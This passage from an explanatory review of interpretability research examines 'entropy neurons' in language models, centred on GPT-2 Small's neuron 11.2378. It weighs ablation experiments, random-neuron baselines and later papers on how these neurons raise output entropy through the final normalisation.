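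Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by mean-ablating each neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's standard deviation fixed at its original value. If the first ablation changes the loss by 0.010 and the second by 0.002, for example, then 80% of the neuron's effect depends on the normalisation. For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

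### Assessing one published claim

The most detailed claim in the paper by Stolfo and colleagues is that neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, keeps the model from becoming overconfident, especially when a text repeats itself.

They chose six entropy neurons in this layer by looking for large output weights that hardly favour any token over another. This selection used no text, so a misleading set of top examples cannot have influenced it. But they then focused on neuron 11.2378 because it was one of the strongest, and its effect is not typical of the six. On repeated text, entropy rose slightly when they held two of the others at their average values, so those neurons normally make the model more confident.

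The size of the effect depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average. Entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the largest fall was about 20%, which is a better guide to ordinary use. The cap changes only activations above the average, but the ablations on ordinary web text also covered the lower part of the range. A complete account of when the neuron is active would still need passages sampled from its whole activation range.

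As a baseline, the researchers applied both kinds of ablation to 100 randomly chosen neurons and found no significant difference between the results. The comparison would be fairer if the random neurons had equally large weights, since a neuron with small weights can hardly affect the standard deviation. A plot of the whole last layer partly makes up for this by showing that the more a neuron writes in the ignored directions, the more of its effect depends on the normalisation.

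Later papers used other baselines for groups of entropy neurons. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that mean-ablating 30 of them consistently lowered the entropy of a model's answers to questions, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) compares entropy neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. Removing the entropy neurons from the language model Phi-1.5 changed whether its answers came from the prompt or from stored knowledge, and this effect was larger than for about 99% of the random sets.

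Entropy neurons, which change the entropy of the next-token distribution, also recur across models. Gurnee and colleagues list this role among those of the neurons shared by their five GPT-2 models, and Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several other model families. These findings support a claim about the type of neuron, but not about the exact behaviour of 11.2378. The type may also depend on how the models were trained. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had an unembedding that more nearly ignored some directions. The grid-like units in Banino's network also required dropout, so a routine training choice may influence what single units do in both fields.

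*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that entropy neurons stay largely the same when developers turn a base model into an assistant, and concludes that they cannot explain the resulting change in confidence. But this comparison uses the neurons' weights, and the neurons could still be more or less active after the additional training.

The evidence from interventions is unusually clear because the neuron is in the last layer, where no later neurons or attention heads can compensate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides an independent test with versions of GPT-2 that work without the normalisation. If Stolfo and colleagues are right, entropy neurons should lose most of their influence in these models, leaving the models overconfident. The models were indeed overconfident. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in a comparable GPT-2 Small with normalisation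 gave it the same entropy as the version without, but a 2% difference in loss remained. The neurons can therefore account for the change in entropy, but not for all the effects of removing the normalisation.

It is only approximately true that entropy neurons change nothing but confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* reports that removing these neurons made models somewhat more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Shrinking all the scores equally cannot change which token scores highest, so if the models always chose the highest-scoring token, the increase in copying must have come from the neurons' smaller, direct effect on the scores.

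Calling 11.2378 an uncertainty neuron would also be misleading, because it has its largest effect on repeated text, where the model is usually confident and right. There it slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduces the loss on confident wrong ones. The experiments support the claim that this neuron raises entropy, mostly through the final normalisation, but they do not show that its activation measures how likely the model is to be wrong.
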